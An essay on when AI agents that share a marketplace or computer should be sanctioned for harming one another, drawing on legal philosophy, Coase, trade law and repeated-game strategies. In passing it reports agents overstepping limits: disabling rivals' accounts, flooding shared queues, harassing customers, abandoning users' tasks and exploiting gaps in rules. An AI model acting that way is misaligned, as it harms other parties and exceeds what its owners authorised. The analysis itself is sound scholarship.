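People can also disagree about which alternatives an agent had. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that detects a stationary car in its path, 8 seconds away. Its design allows drivers 10 seconds to respond to an alert, so it steers into the safety fence without alerting its driver, Bob, and injures him. A collision would have injured him more severely. The manufacturer considers only those two outcomes and concludes that the car harmed Bob but was justified. Bob says he would have steered clear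 if the car had alerted him. The definition doesn't settle who is right, but it shows that they disagree about whether alerting Bob was a real option.

Each group has found cases that are difficult for the other to explain. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines in prescribing a drug, and the patient dies of a rare allergic reaction to it. Beckers and colleagues object that if following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor can't have harmed the patient, although the doctor clearly did. Richens and colleagues answer that the default should be giving no treatment when the question is how dangerous the drug itself is.

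In response, they imagine that Bob has one dollar, Alice steals some money from him through his credit card, and Eve replaces it out of pity. If Bob's default level is one dollar, Alice's theft does not count as a harm, because he ends up no worse off than that. A marketplace that promptly refunded B's 20 would create the same puzzle, since B's balance would recover but A would still have broken into B's account.

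Later work on AI agents still needs a default against which to measure harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses a causal measure, but defines it relative to a baseline decision. *AgentDoG2* (2026) sorts the real-world harms that agents do into eleven categories, which it describes as based only on consequences. Yet it counts unfair allocation as a harm only if the allocation violates an explicit fairness norm. It seems better to state the baseline openly and ask about rights separately.

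### Losses that wrong nobody

In *Harm to Others* (1984), the philosopher of law Joel Feinberg separated two senses of "harm". One is setting back people's interests, meaning the things they have a stake in. The other is wronging people, by violating their rights without justification or excuse. Feinberg argued that preventing harm to others is a good reason for a criminal law, and for this purpose he counted an act as harmful only if it does both. In a separate essay, he observed that nature and bad luck can defeat people's interests, but only people can invade them. A power cut that closed B's shop would defeat the interests of B's owner, whereas A's owner could invade them by using A.

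Competition produces many setbacks that wrong nobody. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill points out that anyone who succeeds in a crowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment. He argues that the losers have no right to protection from this, because society does better when people pursue their aims without worrying about disappointing their rivals. In his view, society should step in only when someone uses means that are against the general interest, namely fraud, treachery and force.

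Lawyers call such losses *damnum absque injuria*, or loss without legal injury. An English court applied the idea in 1410, when two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival who had opened a school nearby, forcing them to cut their fees from 40 pence a quarter to 12. They lost, and one judge compared them to a miller whose neighbour builds a second mill.

Three centuries later, in *Keeble v. Hickeringill* (1707), a man who caught wild ducks on his pond sued a neighbour who had fired guns to scare them away. Chief Justice Holt found for the pond's owner. He reasoned that anyone may draw pupils away by opening a better school, as in the Gloucester case, but nobody may lie in wait with guns to frighten the children off. His two examples nearly match the two versions of the sellers' case, with pupils in place of customers.

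The American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld explained in 1913 how someone can be free to cause a loss. He thought that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things that they should keep apart.

| Hohfeld's term | Meaning | Example from the marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Someone else owes the holder a duty | A must not tamper with B's account |
| Liberty (Hohfeld's "privilege") | The holder has no duty to refrain | A may offer B's customers a lower price |
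| Power | The holder can change someone's rights or duties | The marketplace can suspend a seller |
| Immunity | Someone else lacks the power to change the holder's rights | A cannot revoke B's permission to sell |

An agent can be at liberty to try something without having a claim to succeed at it. Seller A is at liberty to try to win seller B's customers, and B is at liberty to cut its price to keep them, but neither has a claim to them. Whichever seller fails suffers a loss, but the other breaches no duty by causing it.

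Mill justifies these liberties by their general benefits, so his argument is weaker where competition has none. He concedes that some conflicts of interest arise only because of bad institutions. The agents that flooded a shared job queue with requests are an example. If no rule limited how often an agent could ask, they wronged nobody by asking constantly. But this competition didn't help anyone either, and whoever ran the queue had a good reason to limit each agent's share.

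### Wrongs without losses, and intrusions without blame

A wrong can also occur without a loss. In *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes* (1997), a company had dragged a mobile home across an elderly couple's snow-covered field after they had repeatedly refused permission. The field was unharmed. The jury awarded the couple $1 for the trespass and $100,000 in punitive damages, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld both. Similarly, if A logs into B's account with a stolen password, looks around and leaves, B's takings stay the same, but A has still violated B's claim.

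The two awards in the Jacques' case fit a view that *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury* describes as popular among theorists of tort, the law of civil wrongs. On this view, compensation addresses the harm and punishment addresses the wrong. The couple suffered almost no harm, so nearly the whole sum was for the wrong.

What should we say about people who cross a right for a good reason, or by accident? The philosopher Peter Vallentyne offers some useful vocabulary in a draft paper, *Defense of Self and Others against Culpable Rights-Violators*. Vallentyne calls any crossing of a right without the holder's consent an intrusion, whether or not anyone is to blame. If the intruder chose to act, the intrusion may be one of three things:

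- A just intrusion, such as suitable self-defence, does not wrong the right-holder.
- A permissible infringement does wrong the right-holder, but something more important justifies it, such as saving a million lives.
- A violation wrongs the right-holder and has no such justification.

A Minnesota case, *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), shows why infringements are worth separating from violations. During a violent storm, a crew kept their ship tied to a dock where it had finished unloading, and the waves drove it against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The court agreed that the crew had acted prudently, but made the ship's owner pay. Some philosophers deny that the crew infringed any right, because they think the dock owner's right never extended to emergencies, but they then need another explanation of why the ship's owner had to pay.

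Suppose a runaway process belonging to agent B is about to fill a shared disk and destroy everyone's data, and agent A shuts it down. If A had no gentler way to save the data, A's owner might owe B's owner compensation for the lost work, but A has done nothing that calls for a sanction.

Accidents are more controversial. Feinberg's definition excuses someone who could not have known better, so an unavoidable accident wrongs nobody. Vallentyne judges an act by the facts, not by what the person believed, so someone who intrudes on a right through unavoidable ignorance may wrong the right-holder without being culpable. An infant who hits you, or a person whom the wind blows into you, makes no choice, so the intrusion on your rights is neither just nor unjust.

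An agent that sees only a harmful act can't tell whether the operator behind it intended the harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) classifies the harms that agents do by whether the operator meant to cause them. In one of its examples, an agent instructed to reduce customer cancellations discovers that guilt-laden messages work, sends more and more of them, and ends up harassing people. The operator didn't intend this, but the recipients get the same messages that a malicious operator would have sent. They can ask for the messages to stop without knowing which kind of operator they are dealing with, but they would need to know more to blame the operator.

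### Who may be harmed in self-defence?

Suppose A's script is deleting B's files and B can stop it only by crashing A. Philosophers call A liable to defensive harm if B would not wrong A by crashing it. On Vallentyne's account, defensive harm is just when it reduces the harm that the defender faces from intrusions, does no more damage than that requires, and is proportionate.

Responsibility affects how much the defender may do. Imagine that B has three options:

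| B's option | Cost to A | Cost to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Block one of A's processes | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Shut A down | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If A is not responsible for the attack, Vallentyne's rule lets B block the process, which does the least total harm, but does not support shutting A down. If A is fully responsible for the 10 that B stands to lose, the permitted total harm rises from 9 to 19, and B may shut A down. Vallentyne drops the proportionality requirement when the attacker is fully culpable, which he admits is radical.

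Other philosophers, including Michael Otsuka and Jeff McMahan, hold that nobody may justly harm an intruder who bears no responsibility at all. Vallentyne allows a little harm even then, because a person blown into you by the wind is still intruding on your rights, unlike a bystander. Agents can easily confuse the two. In Anthropic's translation experiment, an agent that struck back at the apparent author of disguised code would have harmed a bystander, however carefully it limited the damage.

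Defence and punishment have different justifications. B may crash A because this protects B's files, and Vallentyne makes no appeal to retribution. Suppose instead that A's script has finished, A cannot run it again, and A's owner has paid for the damage. Keeping A locked out for another day would then not protect B. It might still be an appropriate sanction, but only if A had broken a known rule, which defence does not require.

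The boundary is less clear in practice, partly because Vallentyne counts unpaid compensation as a continuing harm. B could therefore act defensively to obtain payment long after the attack. Vallentyne also allows defensive harm that works by deterring other attackers, within the limits that each target's own conduct sets.

A right of self-defence may not stop a fight. Vallentyne thinks that intruders who have made no real choice, such as infants, keep a right to defend themselves even against someone justly defending against them. If software agents also make no real choices, two of them could each be entitled to resist the other. The translation agents at first had no way to know that their instructions conflicted, so each could have described its countermeasures as defence.

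### What can an AI agent have a right to?

An agent can have rights in the sense used here without having moral status, that is, without its welfare mattering for its own sake. If a city assigns a parking space to a delivery van, other drivers must leave the space free, but they owe this to the van's owner or to the city, not to the van. An agent's right can likewise be to an account, a quota or a permission that the system's rules assign to it. It can also be a right that its owner already has, such as ownership of the data the agent handles.

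*Owner-Harm* (2026) sets out some of what a record of such rights would contain. It defines an agent's owner as whoever deploys the agent, grants it access to resources and is accountable for what it does. Each owner has a "trust boundary", which marks the interactions the owner has authorised.

However, the paper's definition of harm to an owner doesn't use this boundary. It requires only that the agent's actions help cause the owner to end up worse off than at the start. An agent that sells its owner's falling shares could therefore count as harming the owner, even if the sale halves the loss. Reading the owner's private files without permission would not count if it did no damage. The boundary is therefore a better guide than the definition to whether anyone has violated a right.

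Because these rights usually belong to owners, an agent can't always waive them. If B's owner agrees to let A take over B's account, A wrongs nobody by doing so, even if it interrupts B's work. B can agree to this itself only if its owner has given it that power, in Hohfeld's sense. In some of the truces in Anthropic's experiment, the losing agents gave up tasks that their users had set them, which they may not have had the power to do.

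Designers also need to separate what an agent can do from what it may do. Having the password to B's account makes A able to change the account, but doesn't give A permission to do so. The translation agents had instructions to install their own versions of a program, but apparently nobody had given any of them a right to have the others leave its version in place. An agent that overwrote another's version therefore caused a loss without clearly violating a right. Disabling another agent's account is easier to classify as a wrong, provided the system assigned each account to one agent and forbade the others to interfere with it.

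A quota can be a claim or only a liberty, and the difference matters when resources run short. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a minute and its operator gives each of 12 agents a quota of 100. If all the agents use their full quotas, they will send 1,200 requests. If the quota is a claim to have 100 requests served, the operator has promised more than it can deliver and will wrong at least some of the agents' owners. If the quota is only a liberty to send up to 100 requests, with no guarantee of service, the agents whose requests go unserved suffer a loss but are not wronged. An agent that stayed within its own quota has not wronged the others in either case.

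## Should agents sanction every loss or only violations of rights?

Agents can suffer losses without being wronged, so a designer has to decide whether to sanction every agent that causes a loss or only those that violate rights. Sanctioning only violations of rights, and letting agents bear their other losses themselves, seems the better default, but it needs a second remedy for harms that the rules failed to foresee.

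### The case for sanctioning only violations

The argument for the narrower policy has four premises:

1. Where agents' goals conflict, some losses are unavoidable.
2. Punishing every loss deters competition that benefits other people.
3. Punishing an agent that broke no rule gives it a new grievance, which it is likely to act on.
4. An agent can obey a rule it knows in advance, but it often can't foresee what its actions will cost others.

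Suppose a customer wants one lamp and sellers A and B both stock it. Whichever seller makes the sale, the other is worse off than if it had made the sale, so a marketplace that sanctioned every loss would have to issue a sanction for every lamp sold. A would have to leave the market to be sure of never taking a sale from B. But only the losses that come from competing for the same sale are unavoidable in this way. A could compete with B without disabling B's account, just as the agents in Anthropic's job queue could have competed for places without flooding it.

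Competition can also create gains larger than the losses it causes. Suppose B sells ten lamps a day at 12 each. They cost B 10 each, so B makes a profit of 20 a day. A can get the same lamps for 9 each and sells them for 10, so all ten customers switch.

| | Change when A undercuts B |
|---|---|
| A's profit | +10 |
| Customers' savings | +20 |
| B's profit | −20 |
| Total | +10 |

If A has to pay 20 for B's loss, it ends up 10 worse off than if it had stayed out, so it won't offer the discount. A pays for everything B loses but gets no credit for what the customers save. Economists call a loss like B's a pecuniary externality because it reaches B only through prices, and the usual view is that a well-functioning market needs no correction for it. In the lockout, by contrast, A gained 15 and B lost 20, a net loss even before counting the customers who went without, so deterring lockouts sacrifices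 nothing useful.

Now suppose B treats the discount as an offence and disables A's account for a day. Only B has broken a rule, so A now has the better complaint, and the marketplace has a violation to deal with where before it had none.

Publishing the loss-based rule in advance would not fix this. If the marketplace announces that it will fine anyone who causes a loss, and then fines A 20, it has caused A a loss, so its own rule calls for another fine. The marketplace can avoid this only by exempting authorised fines, which means distinguishing permitted losses from forbidden ones. A violation-based rule already makes that distinction. A properly imposed fine violates no right, so the rule does not call for another fine.

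This shows only which responses the rules would justify. Limiting sanctions to violations removes a good reason to retaliate, but agents may still retaliate without one. An agent that overlooks its own part in a conflict, as Gemini did in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, will treat even a deserved sanction as a wrong.

The argument from foresight is that A can read the rule against tampering before it opens for business and comply without knowing anything about B. To comply with a ban on causing losses, A would need to know B's prices and stock and what B's customers would otherwise have done. The same discount costs B 20 on an ordinary day and nothing when B has sold out. B could also exaggerate its losses, which A has no way to check. Still, some losses are easy to foresee, and some rules are hard to apply. For example, a rule requiring agents to act "reasonably" also requires them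 to predict losses.

The premises are good reasons not to sanction every loss, but they don't show that an agent should never have to compensate others for a loss it caused lawfully.

### Debts for side effects

*Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* starts with losses and turns to rights only later. It uses the economic idea of an externality, an effect of a decision on someone who had no part in making it. The author asks readers to imagine that they could gain $100,000 through an act that costs someone else $20,000. The total gain is large, but the other person never agreed to the act. The author suggests treating whatever it would have taken to get their agreement as a debt. Ideally, the two would negotiate beforehand. Where this is impractical, the author would accept a norm that lets people impose reversible losses on others, provided they reverse those losses and share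 the remaining gain.

Without some limit, A would owe B for the discount. In the essay, the limit is each person's boundaries, which define what they may decide without asking anyone or owing anything. If Alice dislikes Bob's haircut, Bob owes her nothing, even if she dislikes it more than he likes it, though she can offer to pay him to change it. Likewise, if Alice enjoys the haircut, she doesn't owe Bob for it. In Hohfeld's terms, Bob has a liberty to choose his haircut, and Alice has no claim against him.

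Readers of the essay pressed the author on the harder problem of where to draw the boundaries. One changed the example so that the $100,000 came from serving customers better and the $20,000 was what a competing business lost when its customers left. This reader saw no debt, and compared paying the competitor to making race winners share their prize money with the losers.

The author agreed only about competition that leads to good results. A business does well to become cheaper by cutting waste, but doing so by neglecting safety calls for intervention. The author's main example was the race to build artificial general intelligence. Developers might feel less pressure to skimp on safety if they expected to share the gains widely. The author first wrote that many AI firms had already committed to sharing the gains, but corrected this after a reader could find no firm that had.

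Another commenter asked who has the authority to tell good savings from bad ones. If a company fires one worker and expects the others to work a little harder, the owners gain, as do customers who care mainly about price. The remaining workers lose, and customers who care about service may lose too. The commenter said that no standard notion of fairness settles who owes what to whom.

In reply, the author accepted that standards vary between places and areas of life, and suggested that people with different goals could vote on which rules to enforce. The author then sketched a position in which people who break the rules owe compensation, and people who follow them have "no consensus-recognized debt". Although the essay began with losses, this position is very close to the violation-based view because it uses rules to determine which losses count.

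If agents A and B each use a private sense of fairness to work out who owes what, each may sincerely believe that the other hasn't given all it owes.

### Who is harming whom?

Charging people for side effects assumes that we can tell whose decision caused the harm. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, the economist Coase (1960) argued that such harm is reciprocal. In one of his examples, noise from a confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor working next door, but stopping the machinery would have harmed the confectioner. The noise had bothered no one until the doctor built a consulting room beside the machinery. Coase argued that we should decide which of the two may harm the other, with the aim of avoiding the more serious harm.

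In the sellers' case, a ban on discounts would save B 20 but cost A 10 and the customers 20.

Coase's best-known example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbouring farm and destroy crops worth $1 a ton.

| Steers in the herd | Total crop loss | Loss added by the last steer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | $3 | $2 |
| 3 | $6 | $3 |
| 4 | $10 | $4 |

If the cattle-raiser is liable for the damage, a third steer adds $3 to what the cattle-raiser owes. If the cattle-raiser is not liable, the farmer would pay up to $3 to keep the herd at two, so a cattle-raiser who adds a third steer gives up that $3. The steer costs the cattle-raiser $3 either way, so the herd will be the same size under both rules, and the law affects only which of them ends up richer.

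This result requires clear rights and costless bargaining. Coase stressed that real bargaining is often expensive, particularly when smoke or noise affects many people. The parties may then have to keep the rights the law first gave them, even if a different arrangement would be worth much more.

Software agents may bargain more easily than farmers, since they can exchange offers in milliseconds. But each agent also has to know who the other is and whether it has the authority to commit its owner.

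Coase's argument supports the violation-based view in part, because B's loss alone can't determine whether A or B should give way. A system of rights can settle that. But the argument also weakens the view, because it implies that rights are choices someone has to justify, and Coase thought a good choice depends on the value of what each arrangement gains and gives up.

English judges had long made such comparisons. In 1752, a judge refused to stop a building that would block a neighbour's view, because if blocking views were unlawful there could be no great towns. In *Andreae v. Selfridge* (1938), a London hotel lost guests to noise and dust from a department store's building works. The Court of Appeal reasoned that the hotel might lose every guest and still have no cause of complaint if the store used reasonable skill and took reasonable precautions.

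This suggests that the people who write a marketplace's rules should consider losses of every kind, including those of customers and of sellers who break no rule, while an agent that has just suffered a loss should ask only whether someone broke the rules. The agent knows its own side of the case best, so it is poorly placed to weigh everyone's losses again.

### Liability without fault

The law sometimes makes people pay for damage even if they took every reasonable precaution. This rule, called strict liability, still covers only losses that violate someone's rights. Coase's liable cattle-raiser, for example, pays for damaged crops because they belong to the farmer, but would owe nothing to a rival who lost customers to cheaper beef.

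Strict liability has clear attractions for AI agents because nobody has to prove what the agent intended or how careful its owner was. In the case of the restart script that accidentally shut down B's processes, if A's owner has to pay only for carelessness, B's owner may bear the loss from an accident it could do nothing to prevent. Under strict liability, A's owner pays, and nobody has to accuse A of an attack.

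Liability also gives A's owner a reason to look for cheap precautions. In Coase's example, a cattle-raiser who is liable for crop damage can fence the land for $9 a year. He would pay for the damage while his herd was small and put up the fence once it reached four steers. *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* suggests requiring everyone to carry liability insurance, as American drivers must, so that people can pay what they owe.

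Victims who can count on payment have less reason to avoid damage. Coase imagines a strip of land on the cattle's route to a brook, where it would cost $11 to grow a crop worth $10. Nobody would normally farm it, but if the cattle-raiser must pay for damage, the farmer could plant the strip, let the cattle destroy the crop and collect $10. The farmer would lose $1 and the cattle-raiser would lose $10, so the cattle-raiser would pay the farmer not to plant. An agent could exploit liability in the same way by placing a fragile process where a busy agent is likely to disrupt it. A liability rule for agents should therefore reduce or refuse payment for damage that the victim invited.

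### When the rules have gaps

A system that sanctions only violations can't sanction harms that its rules permit. Suppose the marketplace forbids tampering with accounts but lets buyers reserve goods for free. A reserves all ten of B's lamps each morning and cancels each evening. B loses its 20, as it did in the lockout, but A has broken no rule. Hammond and colleagues' restaurant-booking assistant exploits a similar gap, and an agent that searches thousands of options for the most profitable one is likely to find others.

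Rules can also be unfair. If the marketplace sells its own lamps and always lists them first, B will lose customers but won't be able to claim that its rights were violated. Coase warned that the officials who write regulations are fallible and subject to political pressure, and a private marketplace may have even less reason to be impartial.

The marketplace could punish A anyway for the reservations, but then A could not know in advance what was forbidden. It would be better to let B complain about the loss without accusing A of a violation. International trade law has such a procedure, called a non-violation complaint.

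Countries negotiate trade agreements partly to lower one another's tariffs. A government can then take back much of the benefit by other means, such as a tax or regulation that happens to burden imports. According to *Jamieson Greer on the Non-Violation Remedy* (2026), officials at a 1933 League of Nations conference in London listed domestic measures that could undermine a tariff agreement, but worried that they could never make the list complete. So they also drafted a general clause to cover anything they had missed. Later trade agreements adopted both the specific prohibitions and the general clause.

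The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) treat the two kinds of complaint differently.

| | Violation complaint | Non-violation complaint |
|---|---|---|
| What the complaining country must show | The other country broke an obligation (the WTO then presumes a loss) | A lawful measure took away a benefit that the country could reasonably expect |
| What the other country must do | Bring the measure into line with the rules | Make a "mutually satisfactory adjustment", though it may keep the measure |
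| Possible final settlement | Withdrawal of the measure, with compensation only as a stopgap | Compensation alone can be enough |

B could use a similar procedure against the reservations. It would argue that sellers joined the marketplace expecting to be able to sell their stock, and that A had taken this benefit away. A could settle by paying B or reserving fewer lamps, without admitting wrongdoing. The marketplace could then write a rule against mass reservations, so that the next agent to make them would commit a violation.

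The discount would not qualify. CSIS's *Straight to Rebalancing?*, a think-tank analysis, explains that the complaining country must show it could not reasonably have anticipated the measure when it made the deal. Any seller that joins a marketplace can anticipate that a rival might charge less. This requirement protects ordinary competition while covering an abuse that nobody thought to forbid.

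CSIS reports that no non-violation complaint has ever succeeded at the WTO, largely because the anticipation test is so hard to meet. The United States lost a complaint it brought in 1996, in which it argued that Japan's domestic regulations had deprived American makers of photographic film of the benefit of lower tariffs. Trade scholars disagree about whether the complaining country may withdraw trade concessions, as it could after a violation, if the two countries can't agree on an adjustment.

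Even so, governments worry about such complaints. For nearly three decades, WTO members agreed not to bring them over intellectual property, but in March 2026 a ministerial conference in Cameroon ended without renewing the agreement. Gopakumar, in *The looming spectre of ‘non-violation complaints’*, warns that this puts generic medicines and affordable farm supplies at risk. *Pending the Moratorium* (2026), from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, argues that the complaints still do not apply to intellectual property. *The Future of the TRIPS Agreement Non-Violation / Situation Complaint Moratorium* (2026) doubts that a flood of cases will follow. But a remedy that rarely succeeds can still discourage lawful and useful policies if governments fear having to defend them. Agents' owners might react similarly, so a marketplace should allow such complaints only in exceptional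 cases.

It should also stop agents from treating compensation as permission to break the rules. The United States has suggested that countries hurt by its national security tariffs could bring non-violation complaints, which would avoid a ruling on whether the tariffs are justified. CSIS objects that governments would learn from this that it is "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". An agent with a rich owner could likewise disable B's account whenever doing so was worth more than the payment. The WTO's rules partly guard against this by requiring a panel to find that a measure breaks no rule before treating the case as a non-violation complaint.

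### Telling enforcement from extortion

B might receive any of three demands, and refusing any one of them would cost it 20.

| Demand | What B would lose | Is B entitled to keep it? | Type of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay A 10, or A will disable B's account for a day | A day's profit | Yes | Extortion |
| Leave A's account alone, or the marketplace will fine B | The amount of the fine | Not after tampering | Enforcement |
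| Sell to A at a discount, or A will buy elsewhere | The profit on A's order | No | Hard bargaining |

If B considers only its losses, it can't tell the extortionist, the marketplace and the buyer apart. It can distinguish them by comparing each demand with what it would have if everyone respected one another's rights. The extortionist demands payment for something B already has a right to. The marketplace takes something from B only if B first violates one of A's rights. The buyer withholds a benefit that B never had a claim to.

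If every loss justified a sanction, an extortionist could nearly always find a loss to use as an excuse. Agent A might tell agent B that B's discount last week cost A 20, and that B must now pay 10 or have its account disabled. If only violations of rights justified sanctions, B could reply that it was entitled to offer the discount and that A has no right to disable its account.

Blackmail is a harder case. Suppose A threatens to publish true but embarrassing facts about B's owner unless B pays. A may be free to publish the facts and free to ask for money, yet the law commonly forbids A to demand money for not publishing. Rules that list permitted actions therefore also have to cover what agents may demand in return for not taking them.

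### Should rational agents ignore threats of punishment?

An agent that recognises extortion still has to decide whether to give in. Yudkowsky and some other decision theorists hold that ideally rational agents would not give in to threats that others make only to influence them. If A can predict that B won't give in, and disabling B's account would leave A worse off, A gains nothing by threatening to do it.

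B doesn't have to refuse every time. Suppose A demands 10 and would lose 5 by carrying out the threat. If B gives in with probability *p*, A's expected gain is 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*), which is negative whenever *p* is below 1/3. B can therefore give in slightly less than a third of the time and avoid some of the damage while keeping the threat unprofitable.

Yudkowsky applies similar reasoning to bargaining. In an example from the discussion of *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory*, two agents are splitting $100 and each believes it deserves $60. If both hold out, neither gets anything. One agent could instead accept the other's demand slightly less than two-thirds of the time. The other agent would then expect slightly less than $40, the share its partner considers fair, so it would gain nothing by insisting on $60. Its partner would expect nearly $27 instead of nothing.

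A commenter on the essay pointed out that this works only if the other side knows about the policy, either because the agents can communicate or because they deal with each other repeatedly under stable identities. It also fails if A would profit from carrying out the threat. A gained 15 from the lockout, so it would have a reason to disable the account even if B refused every demand. B would then need better security or a marketplace that imposes sanctions.

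More troublingly, agents could apply this reasoning to legitimate sanctions. A fine that exists only to deter is also a threat meant to influence behaviour. Some supporters of Yudkowsky's approach accept that such punishment would not work on sufficiently intelligent agents. They make an exception for penalties that the enforcer would want to impose even if they deterred no one. For example, a lender repossesses a house to recover its money, so a borrower would be foolish to assume the lender is bluffing.

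Critics have two main replies. One is that an enforcer who deals with many agents usually does want to follow through, because the others are watching. The marketplace may spend more on collecting a fine from A than the fine is worth, and still come out ahead if this deters a hundred other sellers. The other is that an enforcer or extortionist can commit to never backing down, just as a target can commit to never giving in. If both do, the threat is carried out and everyone loses. It is not clear that rationality alone favours either side.

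The replies seem right about large enforcers, but the exception for penalties worth imposing whether or not they deter anyone is still useful to designers. For example, suspending a seller that tampers with accounts protects the other sellers. The marketplace therefore has a reason to suspend even an agent that ignores threats, and the agent can predict this.

A shared baseline of rights also helps with mutual stubbornness. If A and the marketplace accept the same rules, A can refuse demands to give up its own rights and still accept penalties for violating someone else's. But an agent that considers the rules rigged may treat every fine as extortion and resist it, which is a practical reason to assign rights fairly.

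Some of the dispute may come from describing law as a system of threats. Miotto, in *Don't Feel Threatened by Law*, argues that legal systems rarely address citizens through conditional threats, although most legal and political philosophers assume they do. If Miotto is right, an agent could have a firm policy against giving in to threats and still obey the law. Sanctions would still leave the sanctioned agent just as badly off, so an agent that cares only about such losses might not distinguish law from threats.

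Developers can also reduce the number of threats that agents make. *Symmetry between two types of anti-threat measures* points out that every threat that is carried out involves both a threatener and a target, so averaged over all agents, the harm from making threats equals the harm from receiving them. A developer that doesn't know which role its agents will usually play therefore has as much reason to stop them from extorting others as to help them resist extortion. This changes if a few bad actors make most of the threats, because a responsible developer may then have little influence except over the targets. Even then, Claude's behaviour in Vending Bench Arena suggests that developers should check how training for one role affects the other.

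## How can a sanction avoid being answered with another?

A sanction is a loss to the agent that receives it, so an agent that retaliates for losses will retaliate even when it deserved the sanction. Tit for tat has the same flaw, so a single mistake can lead two players that use it to retaliate against each other repeatedly. In *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986), the economist Robert Sugden proposed giving each player a standing, a record of whether it is currently in the right (good) or owes amends (bad). When a player in good standing responds to a wrong, the response does not count as another wrong.

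### Keeping track of who is in the wrong

*Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives the full rule, in which a player's standing after each round depends on its own move and on both players' standing before the round.

| Player's standing | Other's standing | New standing if the player cooperates | New standing if the player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
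| Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Good | Bad |

Cooperating always earns good standing. Defecting leads to bad standing unless the defector was in good standing and its target was in bad standing. A player using contrite tit for tat defects only in that situation. It cooperates when it is in bad standing itself, even though it can expect the other player to defect.

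Suppose both sellers use this strategy and B slips in round 2.

| Round | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff | Standing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 | Both good |
| 2 | cooperates | defects by mistake | 0 | 5 | A good, B bad |
| 3 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 | Both good |
| 4 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 | Both good |

Over rounds 2 and 3 each seller earns 5 instead of 6, and then cooperation resumes. If 1% of attempts to cooperate fail, a failure happens about once every 50 rounds and lowers each seller's earnings by 1, so each averages about 2.98 per round. Sellers playing tit-for-tat with the same error rate end up earning 1 per round.

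Further errors only prolong the recovery. If B defects by mistake again in round 3, both sellers earn 1, B stays in bad standing, and it can make amends in round 4. If both sellers defect by mistake in the same round, both are in bad standing and both cooperate in the next. Two tit-for-tat players would go on defecting after the same mistakes.

A self-interested B does better to accept the response in round 3 if the chance *w* of meeting again is above 1/3. B could defect again and get 1 instead of 0, but A would then defect in round 4 too, and B would get 0 there instead of 3. Defecting on purpose in the first place also leaves B worse off if *w* is above 2/3, since it brings 5 and then 0, while cooperating would bring 3 in both rounds.

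A tit-for-tat player's threat to retaliate can be hard to believe, because retaliating often leaves the player worse off. Under contrite tit for tat, however, A gets 5 in round 3 if it retaliates and 3 if it doesn't, and cooperation follows either way, so A does better by carrying out the threat.

Sugden proved that contrite tit for tat is evolutionarily stable, meaning that no other strategy can spread in a population that uses it. The proof requires a small chance of error. Without errors, players that always cooperate would do as well as contrite players, and could multiply by chance until defectors could exploit them. Occasional errors give contrite players an advantage, because an unconditional cooperator gets 3 where a contrite player would get 5. The anthropologist Robert Boyd made the general version of this argument in 1989.

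Boerlijst and colleagues also ran simulations in which populations began as constant defectors, random new strategies kept arriving, and successful ones multiplied. Contrite tit for tat or a very similar strategy prevailed in 79 of 100 runs when the payoff for exploiting a cooperator was raised from 5 to 5.5, and in 71 when it was cut to 3.5. The strategy did even better when players took turns, which counts in its favour for agents on a shared computer.

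In a game, standing distinguishes a violation from a justified response. Both are the same move, so agents can tell them apart only by checking the record. But standing protects rights only if "defect" means violating a right. If the sellers count a discount as a defection, the cheaper seller will make amends by raising its prices again.

Someone also has to record which agent is in the wrong. Suppose two agents have been defecting in alternate rounds for a very long time. Only the agent that started is in the wrong, and a log of the last hundred rounds won't be enough to tell which one it was. For this reason, Boerlijst and colleagues point out, no strategy with a finite memory of past moves can reproduce contrite tit for tat. One extra bit per player is enough, provided the agents keep it and update it every round. An agent that starts each session with a blank memory would have to store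 the bit somewhere else.

Other strategies get a similar effect without tracking standing. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) describes one called CAPRI, which remembers three rounds. One of its five rules is to accept punishment after mistakenly defecting from mutual cooperation. In *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016), a player changes its behaviour when it recognises its own error, and never has to judge the other player. Like contrite tit for tat, both strategies make the player that made the mistake mainly responsible for ending the conflict.

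### Forgiving at random

Generous tit for tat relies on the victim to end the retaliation. A player using it always rewards cooperation but forgives each defection with a fixed probability *q*. If two such players start retaliating against each other, they will eventually forgive and return to cooperating, and neither has to know who defected first.

How generous can a player afford to be? Write *T* for the payoff from exploiting a cooperator (5 here), *R* for mutual cooperation (3), *P* for mutual defection (1) and *S* for being exploited (0). If the players expect to go on meeting for a long time, the usual answer is

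*q* = min{1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)}.

Each term rules out one way of exploiting forgiveness. A partner that defects once and then cooperates gains *T* − *R*, or 2, and with probability 1 − *q* loses *R* − *S*, or 3, in the next round. The defection brings no net gain on average as long as *q* is at most 1/3. A partner that always defects gets 5 when forgiven and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4*q*, which is at most 3 as long as *q* is at most 1/2. The smaller limit applies, so the player forgives one defection in three.

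After a slip, each defection provokes another with probability 2/3, so an average of two retaliations follow before one agent forgives. In about 9% of cases there are six or more. Each round with a lone defector lowers the pair's combined payoff by 1, so a slip lowers it by 3 on average, compared with exactly 2 under contrite tit for tat.

A generous player loses more against partners that never cooperate. A constant defector averages 2.33 per round against it, while the generous player averages 0.67. The defector would still have done better by cooperating, so the rule deters an opponent that can learn. But an opponent that can't or won't learn will keep exploiting the generous player.

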